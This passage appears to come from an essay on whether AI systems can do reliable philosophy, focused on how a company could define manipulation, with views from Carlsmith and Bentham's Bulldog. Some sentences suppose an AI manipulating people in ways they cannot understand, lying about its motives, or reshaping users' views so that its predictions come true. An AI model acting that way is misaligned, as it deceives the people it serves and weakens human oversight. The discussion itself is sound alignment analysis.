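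His main reply is that people already know things they can't verify. For example, he claims to know that stars still exist after they move beyond the visible universe. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, and their ability to do philosophy was a by-product. If general intelligence gave us some philosophical knowledge by accident, he argues, deliberate effort should be able to give an AI more. He adds that some faulty human intuitions have known causes that an AI might not share. For example, we tend to neglect the scale of a problem because we can't picture it.

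One of the comments at Forethought disputes the example of the stars. We believe the stars still exist because well-tested laws of physics explain why we can't see them, and nothing in those laws makes our own position special. Observations support the laws, and the laws also cover the stars nobody can observe. This is a good description of how trust can extend beyond what people can check, but the company has no tested theory of manipulation that covers both the obvious cases and the disputed ones.

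Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks such systems would likely at least be closer to the right answers than people are.

### Matching the best human work

Carlsmith avoids some of these difficulties by aiming lower. His plan requires a way to get conceptual research as good as that of the best human experts from AI systems capable of it, but it does not require anyone to certify that a piece of this research is true. Those systems could then do an enormous amount of this work, which would eventually lead to a more accurate understanding.

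This makes evaluation easier, because philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which conclusions are right. But Carlsmith considers even that level of agreement a reason for pessimism. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so people will ask whose standard of top quality the AI should match.

A definition of manipulation as good as the best philosophers' would be useful to the company in research. It would not be enough to support a promise to users, because the best philosophers currently defend incompatible accounts.

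Carlsmith has since argued that we need AI systems to be capable of "human-like philosophy", among other things. Much of philosophy is working out how to apply our concepts to unfamiliar cases, and AI systems will constantly have to do this. There may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept such as manipulation, but we still want an AI to extend it in a way we would endorse. Teaching an AI to do so may be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

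Manipulation is one of his main examples of a concept where mistakes could do permanent harm. A superintelligent AI might influence people in ways they could not understand, so it would have to judge for itself which of these were manipulative. He does not think its concepts must match ours exactly, because two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters. An AI that is unsure can also often ask. He also thinks that recognizing the most dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or lying about its own motives, does not require subtle philosophy.

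If he is right, success in mathematics and forecasting is weak evidence that an AI will handle manipulation well. The company would learn more from how people apply the concept to new cases. Bentham's Bulldog argues that an AI should find a question easier to answer if the answer depends on our attitudes, since we can check what people would care about under given conditions. The company could describe some new kinds of influence to a thousand users, ask which are manipulative, and check whether the AI predicted their answers.

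This would give part of the question a decisive check. It would not cover influence too complicated to explain, or what users would think after years of reflection, and the users might split evenly. The company would also have to ask people who had not been talking to the AI, because an AI that changed how its users think about manipulation could make its own predictions come true.
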